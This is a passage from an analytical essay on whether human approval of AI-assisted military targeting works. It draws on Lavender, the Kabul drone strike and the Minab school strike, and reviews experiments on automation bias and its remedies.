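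The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports that targets were approved within seconds were probably wrong. Drawing on a later Washington Post investigation, they attribute the army's use of Lavender to the level of confidence its commanders accepted.

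That explanation places the problem higher up the chain of command. If commanders had decided that a fairly weak indication was enough, a junior officer could spend an hour on a file and still approve it correctly under the rules. The same applies to the number of civilian deaths the army was willing to accept. The NZ Herald cites the Israeli group Breaking the Silence, which collected soldiers' testimony that this limit had risen to about 15 civilians for one low-ranking Hamas member. The army says its assessments follow the law of armed conflict.

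### Kabul and Minab

On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The strike did not use an autonomous weapon. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport, and American forces were looking for a white Toyota that might carry another bomb. They followed Ahmadi's white Toyota for about eight hours and mistook the water containers he loaded into it for explosives.

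An Air Force inquiry found no violation of the law. It blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. Video showed a child at the site two minutes before the launch. The people watching had far longer than 20 seconds, but they used the time to build a mistaken case.

The worst recent case involved both human approval and large-scale use of AI. On 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people, about 120 of them children. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which relies largely on Bloomberg's account of an unpublished Pentagon investigation, reports that people kept the final authority over what to attack. No evidence suggests that an AI chose the school by itself.

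The school struck in Minab, Iran, stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. By 2018, satellite pictures showed a football pitch and children's play markings. An American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the targeting database, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. Some staff expected Maven, the AI system that helped prepare the targets, to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, said that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault (Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*). Maven had also helped cut hours of work to minutes. The government had reduced the teams that look for risks to civilians, and none of their members reviewed the site (Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause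 the Minab school strike*).

### Why the people in charge missed the errors

The most obvious reason human approval fails is lack of time. The Patriot crew had a minute, and on the first day of the war with Iran, American forces hit a target about every 86 seconds. But more time does not help people who look only for confirmation of what they already believe, as happened in Kabul.

Even a careful reviewer can still approve a wrongful attack if important information is missing. The database entry for the Minab site listed it as military, so the officers who approved the strike could not have found the error by studying the entry longer. They needed a recent picture of the site or the analyst's note from 2019.

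Incentives are harder to prove, because officials rarely record that they felt under pressure. In Kabul, the Americans had just lost 13 people and feared another bomb. Officials said the order for an overwhelming air assault had shortened the time for final checks before the Iran campaign. An officer who delays a strike can expect his superiors to ask why, but nobody may ever investigate the death of a harmless stranger. The Americans at first defended the Kabul strike and admitted the mistake only after journalists investigated what Ahmadi had done that day.

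Training can make review worse. The Patriot crew trusted the system, as the army had taught them to. But better instruction could have helped the officers who relied on Maven to find old intelligence, because they apparently misunderstood what it was checking.

### Is approval only a formality?

*Testing the Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argues that faster decisions leave less time to deliberate, that large numbers of targets make careful review harder, and that AI output looks authoritative enough to encourage deference. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) objects instead that software now determines which options reach a commander. In his example, an AI highlights a single building when aircraft have only minutes of fuel left. The commander can examine that building carefully without learning that there was a better choice. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways point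 out that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover systems that only recommend targets, because officials presume that these systems leave human judgement intact.

*Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* (Global Security Review, 2026) disputes the claim that people approved strikes on Iran in seconds without meaningful review. The Minab strike suggests that people did have real authority in that war, but that it failed to prevent a wrongful attack.

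Critics have shown that human approval can be close to worthless, but not that it has to be, since most of the conditions that made it so were choices. Reviewing the first day's 1,000 or so targets in Iran for half an hour each would take about 500 hours. Working around the clock, 21 people could do that in a day, which is a small number for an air campaign of this size. A reviewer with half an hour and a recent satellite picture would probably have noticed a football pitch. An army that can't find enough reviewers can attack fewer targets. This argument fails only where the time for review really is fixed, as it is for a gun defending against a missile seconds away, and those weapons seldom have to tell one person from another.

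Even if reviewers checked every target correctly, they could still approve far more killing than before, which Shereshevsky considers a more serious problem than automation bias. Armies used to spare many enemies whom they could lawfully have attacked, simply because they could not find them. Shereshevsky contrasts a human process that identifies 100 targets in a year with an AI that produces 50 a day. He and Yuval Shany, another law professor, suggest presuming a strike unlawful if an AI helped to select the target and the harm to civilians exceeds a fixed limit. This presumption would protect civilians near a target more than it would protect a soldier asleep in his barracks.

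### Which remedies have researchers tested?

Explanations have had the most realistic test. In the Israeli experiments, they made soldiers as willing to approve the AI's targets as those of human analysts. They also led to more thoughtful evaluation, according to the abstract reprinted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*. Neither result shows that soldiers approved fewer wrong strikes. An explanation could do harm by making a mistaken recommendation more convincing.

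Simple warnings about AI error seem to do little to stop people from following wrong advice. In one experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants sorted samples of dark and light cells with the help of a simulated AI that gave wrong advice on one type of sample. Participants misclassified 32% of these samples if they had been warned that the AI made errors, 35% if they had not been warned, and 4% if they worked without the AI. The warning seemed to help more in a later phase, when the figures were 15% with a warning and 24% without.

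People could also be required to decide before they see the machine's advice. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a study of face matching, cites preliminary evidence that this reduces overreliance. It is not enough on its own, because Holbrook's participants also decided first and then changed their minds in most cases where the robot disagreed. It probably works better when people have good evidence of their own. Holbrook and colleagues also cite a study that had success with measures that force people to think before accepting advice, but the task was planning healthy meals.

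A system can also block options it classes as unsafe, so that its operator can't choose them. *Don't blame me* (2026) examines this with a simulated AI and suggests that removing options may prevent harm but leave the operator less responsible for the outcome. The simulated AI is always right, but a real one might block the safe option by mistake.

None of these experiments tested a second reviewer. The Air Force inquiry into the Kabul strike recommended a similar role, a strike team member whose job is to question the others' conclusions. After Minab, Palantir added tools to Maven that recheck targets for reasons to disqualify them, and a person familiar with the tools told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies. This is encouraging, but it does not show how many bad targets the tools miss.

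Armies could measure how often their officers approve wrongful attacks. Airports insert pictures of bombs into the X-ray images that baggage screeners watch, and record who notices. A targeting unit could similarly add files on schools and aid workers to its queue, block any actual strike on them, and count how many its officers approve.
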